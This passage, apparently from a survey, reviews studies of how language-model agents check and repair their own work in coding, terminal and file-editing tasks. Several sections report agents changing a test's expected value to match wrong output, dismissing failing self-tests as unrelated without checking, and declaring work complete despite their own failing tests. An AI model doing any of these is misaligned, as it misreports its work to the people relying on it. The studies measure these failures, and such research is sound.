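Each $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Correcting a wrong answer therefore adds $\alpha$, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts $\alpha$, and anything else adds nothing.

After SCoRe training, the model's accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. Training raised the repair rate from about 10% to 14.5% and reduced the share of right answers that the model spoiled from 30% to 2.3%. Those rates put the break-even accuracy at 24% before training and 86% after it. Most of the improvement came from learning when to leave an answer unchanged. SCoRe needs an answer key only during training.

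Later methods train the checking more explicitly. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to mark a step as wrong and then write a corrected one. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), the model can issue a command to backtrack. The software then deletes the failed branch from the model's context and leaves a short note on why the branch failed.

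### What remains unknown about current models

Reasoning models miss many errors even when given a cue to reconsider. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) started two models' reasoning with a correct solution whose result they had changed by 1 or 10. They then added the word "Alternatively" and let the model continue. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached the right answer 28.5% of the time, compared with 94.8% when the number was unaltered. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 37.0%.

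Outsiders can't easily repeat these measurements on the strongest commercial models. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) counted signs of self-correction in Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash using summaries of their reasoning, because the developers don't release the full reasoning. Its counts therefore miss any doubts that the summaries leave out.

There is also little evidence from outside mathematics. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) tested models on an open-ended task with a rule against reusing existing test questions. OpenAI's o4-mini restated the rule and then chose a question that broke it. When the models reflected on a failure and tried again, they repeated the same type of failure in 85% of attempts. The reasoning models improved no more than the others.

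In most of these experiments, the model can consult only its own text. Kim and colleagues expect agents to depend less on written doubt, because a tool's result can contradict a wrong chain of reasoning. They suggest that doubt would then mainly prompt agents to call a tool, but they did not test this. In version B, "Wait, is that correct?" would help if it led the agent to reread the owner's request and list the values in the `Type` column.

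## Command-line agents that check their own work

A *terminal agent* types commands into a computer's command line and reads the output, so it can check its work by running commands, not only by rereading its own text. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how reliable such checks are. They ran ten models on TerminalBench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks such as completing a mathematical proof or speeding up a database query. Each task comes with an official grader.

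Graders can be wrong too. Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected 28 tasks for version 2.1, including one whose tests expected one dialect of the database language SQL while its instructions specified another. No task in the corrected set remains unsolved.

### Grading the first complete solution

A final grade shows whether an agent succeeded, but not whether its checks were right along the way. Luo and colleagues therefore graded an earlier state of the work as well:

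1. The agent attempts the task while the harness records its commands.
2. Three LLM judges read the record and mark the command that first produced a complete solution, meaning one that attempts the whole task and could be submitted, right or wrong.
3. The team replays the commands up to that point in a fresh environment and runs the official grader. The result is $y_c$, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one.
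4. The judges, who don't see the grade, classify the agent's first round of checks on that solution as "error", "no error" or "unresolved". This is $z$. The round ends when the agent starts a repair.
5. The official grade of the finished work is $y_f$.

In one run, GLM-5.2 had to fill the gaps in a proof that $n + m = m + n$, written for the proof checker Coq. It wrote a full proof, which the replay graded as wrong. The agent then compiled the file, and Coq rejected line 13. The agent corrected that part and the file compiled, so the run counts as $(y_c, z, y_f) = (0, \text{error}, 1)$.

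That mistake became visible as soon as the agent compiled the file. The study counts a solution as complete even if the agent has never run it, so the errors it covers include compile failures and crashes as well as silent errors. Detection of silent errors alone is presumably worse than the averages below.

The judges found a complete solution in 96% of 2,669 runs, and 98% of the attempted replays produced a valid grade. On 20 runs with human-checked labels, individual judges were right 77% to 87% of the time, so the second decimal place in the results means little.

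### What the checks caught

Luo and colleagues averaged each measure over three runs per model and then over the ten models:

| Measure | Definition | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking rate | Complete solutions that the agent checked | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| Detection rate, $r_d$ | Wrong solutions whose checks exposed an error | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
| Reliability of an error report | Solutions with an error report that were wrong | 92.65% | 85.48–98.69% |
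| Pass rate of correct work | Correct solutions whose checks found no error | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
| Reliability of a clean result | Solutions with a clean result that were correct | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
| Repair rate, $r_p$ | Detected errors that ended in a correct final solution | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

The agents checked nearly everything, although the prompt in their harness, Terminus-2, doesn't tell them to. Their checks exposed about six in ten wrong solutions, and the agents repaired about half of those. The judges counted an error as detected if a check's output contained evidence of it, even if the agent overlooked that evidence. So the agents may never have noticed some of the errors they failed to repair.

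Others may be mistakes made too early to undo easily. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs in *Failure as a Process* and found that failures typically begin within the first few steps and often stay hidden until the agent can no longer recover.

In the one-round identity, the share of wrong solutions that an agent both catches and fixes is $r_d r_p$. The two averages give $0.6143 \times 0.4936$, or about 30%. This is approximate because a product of averages differs from an average of products whenever the two rates vary together:

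$$\overline{r_d r_p} = \overline{r_d}\;\overline{r_p} + \operatorname{cov}(r_d, r_p)$$

Here, models that repair more of the errors they detect tend to detect fewer, so the covariance between the two rates is negative. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 49.6% of its wrong solutions, and it repaired 75.5% of those, while the small Qwen3.5-9B had rates of 69.8% and 23.7%. Multiplying the two rates for each model and averaging the results shows that 28.8% of wrong solutions were both detected and repaired, on average across models. A stronger model probably makes fewer crude mistakes, so a larger share of its errors are hard to see. GPT-5.5's lower detection rate therefore doesn't mean that it checks less carefully.

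### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Only 31.9% of first complete solutions were correct. Let $a$ be that share, $c$ the chance that a correct solution passes its checks, and $m$ the chance that a wrong one does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a solution with a clean result is correct is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{no error}) = \frac{ac}{ac + (1-a)m}$$

Out of 1,000 first solutions, about 320 are correct and 680 are wrong. With $c = 0.90$ and $m = 0.39$, 288 correct solutions and 265 wrong ones pass the checks. Passing raises the probability that a solution is correct from 32% to about 52%, which is useful but a poor reason to stop working. If 90% of first solutions were correct, a solution that passed the same checks would be correct about 95% of the time.

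The accuracy of the error reports also partly reflects how often first solutions were wrong. The reports were right 92.65% of the time, but an agent that rejected its first solutions at random would have been right 68% of the time.

### How wrong work passes its own checks

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, examined 249 programs that agents had submitted and an independent grader had rejected. The programs had to simulate how materials and structures respond to loads. LLM judges classified the weaknesses in the agents' own checks, often finding several in one run.

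In 73.1% of the cases, the tests covered too little. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested a three-dimensional solver only on a perfect cube, and the solver failed on a distorted shape. In 70.3%, the agent relied on general properties that a wrong program can also have, such as the symmetry of a matrix. A sales agent would make the same mistake if it accepted €51,300 because the figure is positive and matches the sum of the March rows.

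In 28.5% of the cases, the program and its test shared a mistake, so the test passed even though the program was wrong. Kimi K3, for example, misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results. In another 12.0%, a check revealed a discrepancy, but the agent explained it away or changed the test. Kimi K3 once replaced a correct expected value with a calculation that matched its wrong output.

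The study covers only rejected programs, so it doesn't show how often agents with equally weak checks submitted correct ones.

Hamdi and colleagues then gave the testing to a separate agent. The tester received the task description and the compiled program, but not the source code. Only it could approve a submission. With GPT-6 Astra writing and Claude Fable 5.1 testing, the estimated chance that three attempts would all succeed was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for GPT-6 Astra alone and 79.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 alone. But the models working alone had to write each program in one go without running it, so some of the improvement may come from being able to run and revise code.

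A second model can be a poor checker. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked ten models to judge finished code, half of which was wrong. The models' verdicts were right 53% of the time. Seven models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the other three rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

### What the extra work achieves

Despite these weaknesses, the agents' work after their first complete solution raised average accuracy in the TerminalBench study from 31.9% to 57.3%, a gain of 25.4 percentage points. Gains for individual models ranged from 14.6 to 36.5 points.

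Most of this gain comes from fixing errors that the first round of checks exposed. Multiplying each model's share of wrong first solutions by its detection and repair rates gives an average of 18.5 points. The remaining seven points or so must come mainly from wrong solutions that passed the first round but that the agent corrected later. The 61.43% detection rate covers only the first round, so it understates the share of wrong solutions that agents eventually catch.

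Across the ten models, the repair rate had a 0.98 correlation with final accuracy. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign of how much recovery matters. But repaired solutions count toward final accuracy, and a model that repairs solutions well probably also writes them well.

Absolute scores depend on both the harness and the model. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, found that switching from Codex to Terminus-2 with the same OpenAI model lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget per task closed this gap. The best final accuracy in the study was 78.65%, while Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard lists 87.4% for GPT-6 Astra with Codex CLI.

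### Training on the student's own attempts

A common way to improve a small model is to train it to imitate complete runs by a stronger one. The drawback is that the small model practises checking and repair on the stronger model's mistakes, which may differ from its own. Kumar and colleagues encountered a similar mismatch when they trained Gemini to correct its answers.

Luo and colleagues' alternative, *Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation* (SCVD), has the teacher take over halfway:

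1. The student works on a training task until it has a complete solution, right or wrong.
2. The teacher, GLM-5.2, continues from the same conversation and the same state of the computer. A temporary instruction tells it to check the solution against the original requirements, repair any defect and recheck.
3. The team keeps the run only if the final result passes the task's grader, and deletes the temporary instruction.
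4. The student trains on the teacher's part of the run. Its own part remains as context, but it doesn't learn to imitate it.

If $t_c$ is the point of the handover, $x$ the task and $\tau_{<t}$ everything in the run before step $t$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=t_c}^{T-1} \log \pi_\theta\!\left(a_t^{\text{teacher}} \mid x, \tau_{<t}\right)\right]$$

The sum starts at $t_c$, so only the teacher's actions count.

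The temporary instruction addresses several of the weaknesses that Hamdi and colleagues describe. Under it, the teacher must test fresh inputs and edge cases, and must never derive an expected result from the program under test. The grader also matters because GLM-5.2's own checks exposed only 53.8% of its wrong solutions in the main study. Discarding runs that fail grading keeps many of the model's missed errors out of the training data.

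The team trained three Qwen3.5 models on about 7,500 runs each and compared SCVD with imitation of complete teacher runs on the same tasks. They also tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues unlike the training tasks. The figures are percentages of tasks solved:

| Student and benchmark | Before training | Complete teacher runs | SCVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, TerminalBench | 26.59 | 27.72 | 36.33 |
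| Qwen3.5-27B, TerminalBench | 46.44 | 55.06 | 63.30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, TerminalBench | 38.20 | 45.32 | 49.81 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench | 62.00 | 36.13 | 59.80 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SWE-bench | 70.53 | 64.13 | 72.73 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SWE-bench | 65.73 | 53.47 | 70.00 |

On TerminalBench, SCVD added 9.74 to 16.85 points. Better checking and repair explain only part of this improvement, because first solutions also became more accurate, by an average of 5.5 points. The gain from later work grew by an average of 7.2 points, but the breakdown doesn't separate better detection from better repair.

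Starting from the student's own attempts seems to help. When the team changed only who wrote the first part of each run, Qwen3.5-9B reached 33.3% with its own attempts and 29.2% with the teacher's. Results varied by one to five points between runs, so this comparison is less certain than the main one.

### Resistance to correct feedback

An agent may fail to correct an error it knows about, even with good advice. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this under nearly ideal conditions. A model answered a question, and GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake if the answer was wrong. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, but a filter kept the final answer out of its explanation. The first model could try again for up to ten rounds.

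Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below what a model would have reached if it had used all the feedback. On AIME problems, the gap was 15% to 25% even for the best models. OpenAI's o4-mini classified the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, still made at the end. Depending on the task, it attributed 62.8% to 100% of them to the model's failure to use clear and accurate feedback. Most of the others involved faulty feedback.

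The models often kept returning to one or two favourite answers, even on multiple-choice questions that they could have solved by elimination.

Some of this resistance may be reasonable. In a published example, Llama-4-Scout answers that wheat began the Green Revolution, citing Norman Borlaug's work. The feedback implies that another crop came first but doesn't name it, and the model repeats its answer. Many histories do start with Borlaug's wheat, so the answer key is at least debatable.

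Jiang and colleagues found no sign that overconfidence, familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps explained the resistance, and different models got stuck on different questions. Making the answers more random barely helped. Accuracy improved more when the team also drew 25 answers per round and discarded any the model had already tried, but it still fell short of the target.

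Detailed feedback still helped much more than simply marking an answer wrong. On AIME, Llama-4-Maverick scored 73.3% with explanations, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* that the source of the explanation also matters. On olympiad mathematics, open-weight models averaged 43.9% after ten attempts without feedback, 48.6% with their own feedback and 60.5% with feedback from whichever model helped them most. The size of the gain depended more on the model receiving the feedback than on the one giving it, though.

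Current coding agents also benefit from outside feedback. Cuadron and Gupta tested ten agents, which repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing tests during their next piece of work when they received no message about the failure. After a single message that verification had failed, the agents repaired 28% to 60%, with Claude Opus 5.5 repairing the most. False alarms did little damage. When the researchers rejected correct work from GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra at random, the work still functioned after about 98% of the needless repair rounds. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once helped as much as about three rounds of rejection without details.

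## Coding agents that build on their own undetected bugs

A developer who gives an agent one request after another without testing the results has no failures to report to it. The agent then builds each change on the previous ones, including any bugs they contain. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far agents get under these conditions.

### A feature that grows in stages

FEATUREARC consists of 73 tasks. Each one follows a single feature through 2 to 10 stages of development, with an average of 3.6. The team, based at Tencent, reconstructed the stages from the histories of 53 software projects, so each stage is an extension that developers really made. A stage goes as follows:

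1. The agent receives a specification of the new behaviour, including the names and error messages it has to use.
2. It edits the code, runs whatever checks it likes and ends the stage.
3. The harness runs two sets of hidden tests, one for the new behaviour and one for behaviour that already existed. The stage passes only if the code passes both.
4. The agent doesn't learn the result. It gets the next specification in the same conversation and continues from its own code, with no rollback after a failure.

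After the last stage, a further set of hidden tests checks the whole feature on the final code.

In one task, the first stage adds `app.run()`, which starts a run and returns its identifier. The second adds `app.runAndWait()`, which calls `app.run()` and waits for the run to finish. The third lets the feature accept files. Wang and colleagues don't trace a bug through this task, so here is an invented one. Suppose the agent's `app.run()` returns the app's identifier instead of the run's. The agent's own test passes because it checks only that the function returns some text. In the second stage, `app.runAndWait()` uses this identifier to look up the run's status on the server, which has no run with that identifier. If the agent tests the function against a simulated server that reports every run as finished, that test passes too. The hidden tests fail at both stages, even if the new waiting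 code is correct.

### From the first stage to the whole feature

Ten agents attempted every task, for a total of 730 runs. They passed the first stage in 62.7% of the runs and finished with a working feature in 28.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% and 49.3%. Agents succeeded in 44.4% of the runs on tasks with two stages, compared with 1.5% on tasks with five or more.

Most of this drop would occur even if no bug ever affected a later stage, because each extra stage is another chance to fail. Agents that had passed every stage so far passed the next one 70.1% of the time. For a feature of average length, that gives $0.627 \times 0.701^{2.6}$, or about 25%, which is close to the observed 28.5%. Inherited bugs matter more for what happens after the first failure. Of the 525 runs in which the agent failed at least one stage, only 14 (2.7%) ended with a working feature.

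The agents' code passed the hidden tests of new behaviour in 70.2% of stages that followed a passed stage, and in 22.6% of stages that followed a failed one. Some of this gap could arise because a feature that is hard at one stage is also hard at the next, so Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task. In 109 cases, some agents had passed the previous stage and others had failed it, and their average success rates were 72.6% and 29.0% respectively. This comparison controls for the difficulty of the stage but not for the skill of the agents, and those that failed earlier are probably weaker on average. However, the gap also appears for each agent separately, so skill is unlikely to explain most of it.

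The team also had three LLM judges read the failed later stages. The judges attributed 47.1% of the failures entirely to defects from earlier stages and another 25.9% partly to such defects. The first author labelled 90 stages without seeing the judges' answers and agreed with them on all 90.

Cuadron and Gupta ran a more controlled experiment with chains of 20 requests from the histories of Python projects. They had the same model attempt the same request from two starting points: its own code with one undetected mistake in it, and the developers' correct code. The table shows how often the new request failed its own tests, leaving out failures it had merely inherited:

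| Model | From its own code with a mistake | From the developers' code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 25.0% | 5.6% |

The difference for Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two differences are too large for that. When an agent's earlier code had passed all the hidden tests, it was nearly as good a starting point as the developers' code, with a gap of at most 4 points for any model. The harm therefore comes from the mistake, not from building on AI-written code in general. This harm is smaller than in FEATUREARC, probably because successive requests in these chains don't always extend the same feature.

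Agents can also break code that already worked. In FEATUREARC, only 3.3% of the runs that produced a working feature failed the tests of older behaviour. But in the chains of 20 requests, agents broke a passing test at some point in 23% to 43% of attempts. Those chains are longer, and each request starts a new conversation, so the agent remembers nothing about its earlier work.

In one chain, GPT-5.6 added three decorators (short markers that attach extra behaviour to a function) to a library for command-line programs. Two of them were each supposed to register a command when used alone. The next request asked for decorators that developers could stack on one function. In its new conversation, the agent saw in the project's history that the decorators were "only just added in the latest commit" and concluded that it had no earlier behaviour to preserve. It redesigned them, and a decorator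 used alone no longer registered anything. All 41 tests the agent could see for that part of the library passed, but two hidden tests from the previous request failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

### Why the agents don't go back

In FEATUREARC, the agent did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. In the one-round identity, $r_d$ is about 0.05 and $r_p$ is 0.68, so agents caught and repaired about 3.5% of these errors.

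The detection rate is far below the 61% for command-line agents, but that figure included crashes, while the agent's own checks had already missed the errors here once.

The agents' behaviour changed little after a failure. Nine of the ten ran in the same harness, and their median number of tool calls was 4% to 18% higher after a failed stage than after a passed one. Claude Opus 5.5 spent 15.0% of its calls on testing after a failed stage and 15.3% after a passed one.

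*Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) describes the same dependence on visible failures when agents update a project's tests after its code has changed. In one example, Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode all repaired the three tests that the change had broken, but none updated a fourth test that still passed despite being out of date. Codex CLI found the broken tests by running the whole suite, and stopped once every test passed and enough of the code was covered.

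### Passing self-tests

In FEATUREARC, the last self-test passed in 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of new behaviour. The other 47.3% were false greens, a much larger share than the 16.3% in Reflexion's worst case. Across all stages, 50.4% passed the hidden tests, so a passing self-test added very little information.

The previous stage's result was a far better predictor of success. Of the 713 stages that followed a failed stage and ended on a passing self-test, only 24.5% passed the hidden tests. Among stages that followed a passed stage and ended on a passing self-test, 71.3% did. Both rates are within two percentage points of what the previous stage's result alone would predict.

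Failing self-tests were almost as uninformative. The last self-test failed in 367 stages, and 45.2% of those stages passed the hidden tests anyway. Based on these figures, the last self-test failed in about 15% of the stages where the new behaviour was wrong and about 13% of those where it was right. But this calculation uses only the last result in each stage. If a self-test exposes a bug and the agent fixes it before the stage ends, the stage counts as a pass. The figures therefore show that a final self-test reveals little about the bugs that remain, but they don't measure how many bugs the agent removed earlier in the stage.

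Testing the right code helps only somewhat. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B. In about half of them, the first self-test to pass came from the same module or file as the hidden tests, yet 28% of those patches were wrong. Continuing to work rarely helped. In one harness, 25% to 34% of the runs that passed a self-test had a wrong patch at that point, but only 2% to 6% later reached a correct one.

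In FEATUREARC, the judges found that the agent's checks covered every requirement in 68.4% of stages. Those stages passed the hidden tests 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% when the checks covered only some requirements. The first author examined 60 stages in which the agent's checks covered every requirement and passed, the previous stage had not failed, and the hidden tests still failed. In 34 of them, a specification explicitly stated the behaviour that the agent got wrong. In 12, that behaviour could be inferred from the specifications, and in 14, from the code the agent started with. The agents had the information they needed, and their tests covered the right behaviour but sometimes expected the wrong result.

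### Tests that repeat the bug

A self-test can repeat the mistake it is meant to catch, as the sales agent's €180 test did. If the agent runs its faulty `app.run()` and copies the resulting identifier into a test as the expected value, the test will pass every time despite the bug.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured whether models write less effective tests after producing a faulty program. It used faulty programs from five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, that ran without crashing and passed at least half of the benchmark's tests. The models then wrote tests either by continuing a conversation in which they had just produced the faulty program, or in a new conversation that contained only the task description. A test suite detected the fault if a test failed on the faulty program but passed on a correct one. The detection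 rate was about 14% in the continued conversations and 25% in the new ones.

The models seem to have relied on the code whenever they could see it. Adding the task description to the code improved detection by only 1.9 points over the code alone. Asking the models to reason first, or to verify their tests afterwards, didn't close the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with the verification prompt and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults.

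*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) gives an example in Java. A faulty function compares two pieces of text with a method that returns false whenever they are stored as different types, even if the text is identical. A model that saw this function wrote a test that required the result to be false, while a model that saw the correct version wrote one that required it to be true. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from buggy code failed on that code and passed on the fixed version.

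The independent tests still missed three quarters of the faults. A model that misreads an ambiguous description when writing the code may also misread it the same way when writing tests in a new conversation.

Stricter tests also reject more correct work. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 software issues, then ran the tests on 82,579 patches from other agent runs. GPT-5.6's tests rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests rejected 74.1% of the wrong patches and accepted 76.5% of the correct ones. The best agent's tests reproduced the original problem and classified every patch correctly on only 9.2% of the issues.

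One of those issues concerned Caddy, a web server that failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed several addresses. Unlike the official tests, GPT-5.6's test didn't check the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that the official tests reject. It also required an error message for an empty setting, which nobody had asked for, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accept.

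### Failing self-tests that agents dismiss

An agent whose tests often fail on correct code has some reason to distrust a failure, but it can check whether that distrust is justified. In FEATUREARC, 367 stages ended with a failing self-test, and in 321 of them the agent declared the failure unrelated or already present. It had checked this claim in only 23 of those 321 stages, by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage.

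Some of the dismissals were probably right, since almost half of the stages that ended on a failing test passed the hidden tests. But the agents could not know which without running the test on the earlier code. Even that check is not enough when an agent builds on its own work, since a failure that predates the stage may come from a bug the agent introduced one or two stages earlier. In stage two of the invented example, the agent could truthfully call the wrong identifier a pre-existing problem.

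Cuadron and Gupta found signals of this kind when they examined another sample, 300 requests that agents had submitted as complete although the work was wrong. In at least 43 of them (14.3%), the error wasn't silent, because the agent's own test output had named a test that later failed in the hidden grading, and the last mention of that test still reported a failure. The true share may be higher, because agents often print only a summary of their test results.

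### Vulnerabilities behind passing tests

Security flaws are particularly easy to miss with functional tests, which check that a program does what its users want but not whether an attacker can make it do something else.

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, ran seven agent frameworks on 150 security-related programming tasks and obtained 1,030 usable results. They read the 252 patches that passed the functional checks but were flagged by a security scanner or a risk score, and confirmed 170 as silent failures. In 48.2% of these, the agent had left out a necessary protection. In 30.6% it had added a new vulnerability, and in 21.2% it had attempted a defence that was incomplete or could be bypassed.

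In one task, the agent had to repair a program that built an operating-system command from outside input, which let an attacker add their own commands. The agent limited the length of the input and renamed some variables but kept the call that ran the command. The tests passed because they used only harmless input.

Several of the frameworks included a reviewer agent, but it rarely flagged the flaw. In one case, the planning agent forgot to require that file paths stay inside a safe folder, the programming agent followed the plan, and the reviewer checked only whether the program was functionally complete. The 170 cases include only flaws that reached the final patch, so they can't show how often reviewers catch flaws in time. The study also used GPT-4o-mini, a weak model by 2026 standards, and selected some tasks because earlier ones had revealed similar flaws, so 170 in 1,030 isn't an estimate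 of how common such failures are.

Other studies find the problem in more capable agents. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the functionally correct code that agents wrote for its tasks. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs that reassemble a network message from fragments. All three passed the full public test suite, but of the 25 attacks on them that gave a conclusive result, 22 succeeded. The programs joined the fragments without checking for overlaps, although the instructions listed a rule about overlaps.

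Writing a program to pass tests can make it less secure. In the same study, attacks on MiniMax-2.5's web-protocol program succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests. When it had tests, its program passed all of them, but attacks succeeded 42% of the time.

*DualGauge* (2025) explains why agents seldom fix such flaws by themselves. Their own scripts expose practical problems, such as a server that doesn't start or a missing import, so the agents repair those. If a partial defence passes the scripts, the agent has no reason to revise it.

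An insecure first stage may also affect later ones. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) gave five agents the same function to write in repositories where similar code was either secure or insecure. All five wrote much less secure code when the similar code was insecure. The agents hadn't written that code themselves, but an agent extending its own feature sees its earlier code in the same way.

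### Benchmark tests that accept wrong patches

The hidden tests that expose false greens can miss bugs too. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) checked the tests of SWE-bench, the source of the software issues in SWE-bench Verified. They had an LLM write extra tests, then ran them on both the agent's patch and the developers' fix. When the results differed, two of the researchers decided whether the original tests were inadequate. They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. Those tests, together with errors in the program that reads the test logs, had caused the benchmark to record 345 wrong patches as correct.

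One task required a curve-fitting function that could handle missing values in two lists, `x` and `y`. The original test covered only the case where both lists had missing values. An agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and stopped with an error if the lists then differed in length. The patch passed the original test but failed when only `x` had missing values.

*SWE-ABS*, by Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), had an LLM write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then added new tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected 19.8% of 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

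Some of those patches are debatable. In one task, 25 patches passed a database password to another program without first converting it to text, which fails if the password is stored as a number. The developers' fix includes the conversion, but the issue was only a request for a different way to launch the program. As with Caddy, a stronger test can add a requirement that was not in the request.

Mistakes in the hidden tests can skew the results for agents that build on their own code in either direction. Agents complete even fewer features than the scores suggest if the tests miss some bugs, and more if the tests are too strict. In the chains of 20 requests, an LLM judge that reran disputed cases attributed 795 of 4,787 failures to a hidden test that was stricter than the specification or conflicted with it. But another attempt or model had passed 96% of the failed requests from a correct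 starting point, so agents could satisfy nearly all of the tests.

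## File edits and data requests that go wrong without an error message

An agent can write correct code and still damage a file by putting the code in the wrong place. It can also send a sensible request for data and receive data that answers a different request. Whether such mistakes produce an error message often depends less on the model than on the interface between the model and its tools.

### One edit, two ways to address it

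Suppose the sales agent has written this script:

```
1  import pandas as pd
2  orders = pd.read_csv("orders.csv")
3  orders = orders[orders["Date"].str.startswith("2026-03")]
4  orders = orders[orders["Amount"] > 0]
5  print(orders["Amount"].sum())
```

Line 4 tries to remove refunds by keeping only positive amounts, but refunds are positive too. The agent notices this and decides to replace the line with `orders = orders[orders["Type"] == "Sale"]`. Before the edit takes effect, a formatting tool adds a comment at the top of the file, which moves every line down by one.

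If the edit tool selects lines by number, "replace line 4" now overwrites the March filter. The tool reports success, the script runs, and it prints total sales for every month in the file.

With a search-and-replace tool, the agent has to quote the old text, `orders = orders[orders["Amount"] > 0]`. The tool finds it on line 5 and makes the right change. If someone had rewritten that line in the meantime, the tool would have found no match and returned an error.

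Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured how often each kind of edit goes wrong, using 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi constructed the correct result of each edit in advance, then simulated a file that had changed since the agent read it, for example through shifted lines or new indentation. An edit could succeed, fail visibly (a *clean failure*), or change the file wrongly without an error (a *silent failure*). The figures are percentages of edits:

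| Edit format | Correct, file unchanged | Correct, file changed | Silently wrong, file changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and replace, exact match | 100 | 17.6 | 0 |
| Search and replace, ignoring spacing | 100 | 57.1 | 0 |
| Search and replace, fuzzy match | 100 | 97.7 | 2.3 |
| Unified diff | 100 | 37.5–53.6 | 0 |
| Line range | 100 | 0 | 99.1 |

A *unified diff* quotes a few unchanged lines around the change, and a fuzzy match accepts text that is only similar to what was quoted. All five formats work perfectly on an unchanged file, so a test without drift would show no difference between them. Exact matching does poorly in the third column because it fails when the indentation changes, but all of its failures were visible.

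Selecting the function to replace by its name is risky even when the file hasn't changed. In 12.7% of cases, the edit replaced a different function with the same name.

When one edit changes several places, the share of silent failures under fuzzy matching rises from 2.3% to 39%, because the quotation for each place is shorter and resembles more passages in the file. None of these edits failed visibly, so every wrong match damaged the file without warning.

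The risk of a silent error depends on the rule for applying an edit as well as the edit's format. When Althoubi let the exact-match tool use the first of several matches, 2.0% of its edits went silently wrong. Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, the documentation for the edit tool that Claude models use, tells developers to return an error unless the old text occurs exactly once. The tool's `insert` command finds its place by line number alone, so it has no old text to compare with the file.

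### Making a line number checkable

A line number can be wrong even when the file hasn't changed. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) reports that models struggle to produce exact line numbers even when the code they read is numbered. In its experiment, the patch tool skipped the usual comparison with the surrounding lines, and models that used it were far less accurate than models that rewrote the whole file.

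One remedy is to keep the line number and add quoted text that the tool can compare with the file. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a format in which each edit gives a line number and quotes at least one line to delete. In preliminary experiments, requiring the quoted line reduced off-by-one errors.

Can Bölük (2026), in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, instead labels every line the model reads with its number and a short code computed from its content, such as `2:f1` for line 2. The model cites the label in its edit, and the tool rejects the edit if the content of that line no longer matches the code. In the sales example, the label on line 4 would belong to the refund filter and would almost certainly not fit the March filter. (With two hexadecimal digits, a random different line has the same code about once in 256 times.)

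Edit formats that fail visibly have drawbacks too. In Bölük's benchmark of planted bugs, 50.7% of Grok 4's edits failed with the patch format of OpenAI's Codex, which the model apparently hadn't learned. The agent can see such failures, but retrying takes extra output. In *Copy-as-Decode* (2026), search-and-replace edits failed on 11 of 97 documents, each time because the quoted text occurred more than once. Unified diffs avoided this but needed 17% to 64% more tokens than the paper's own format.

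### Refusing when unsure

Althoubi proposes a *pre-action check*, a fixed procedure that accepts or refuses an action before it takes effect. For edits, it works as follows:

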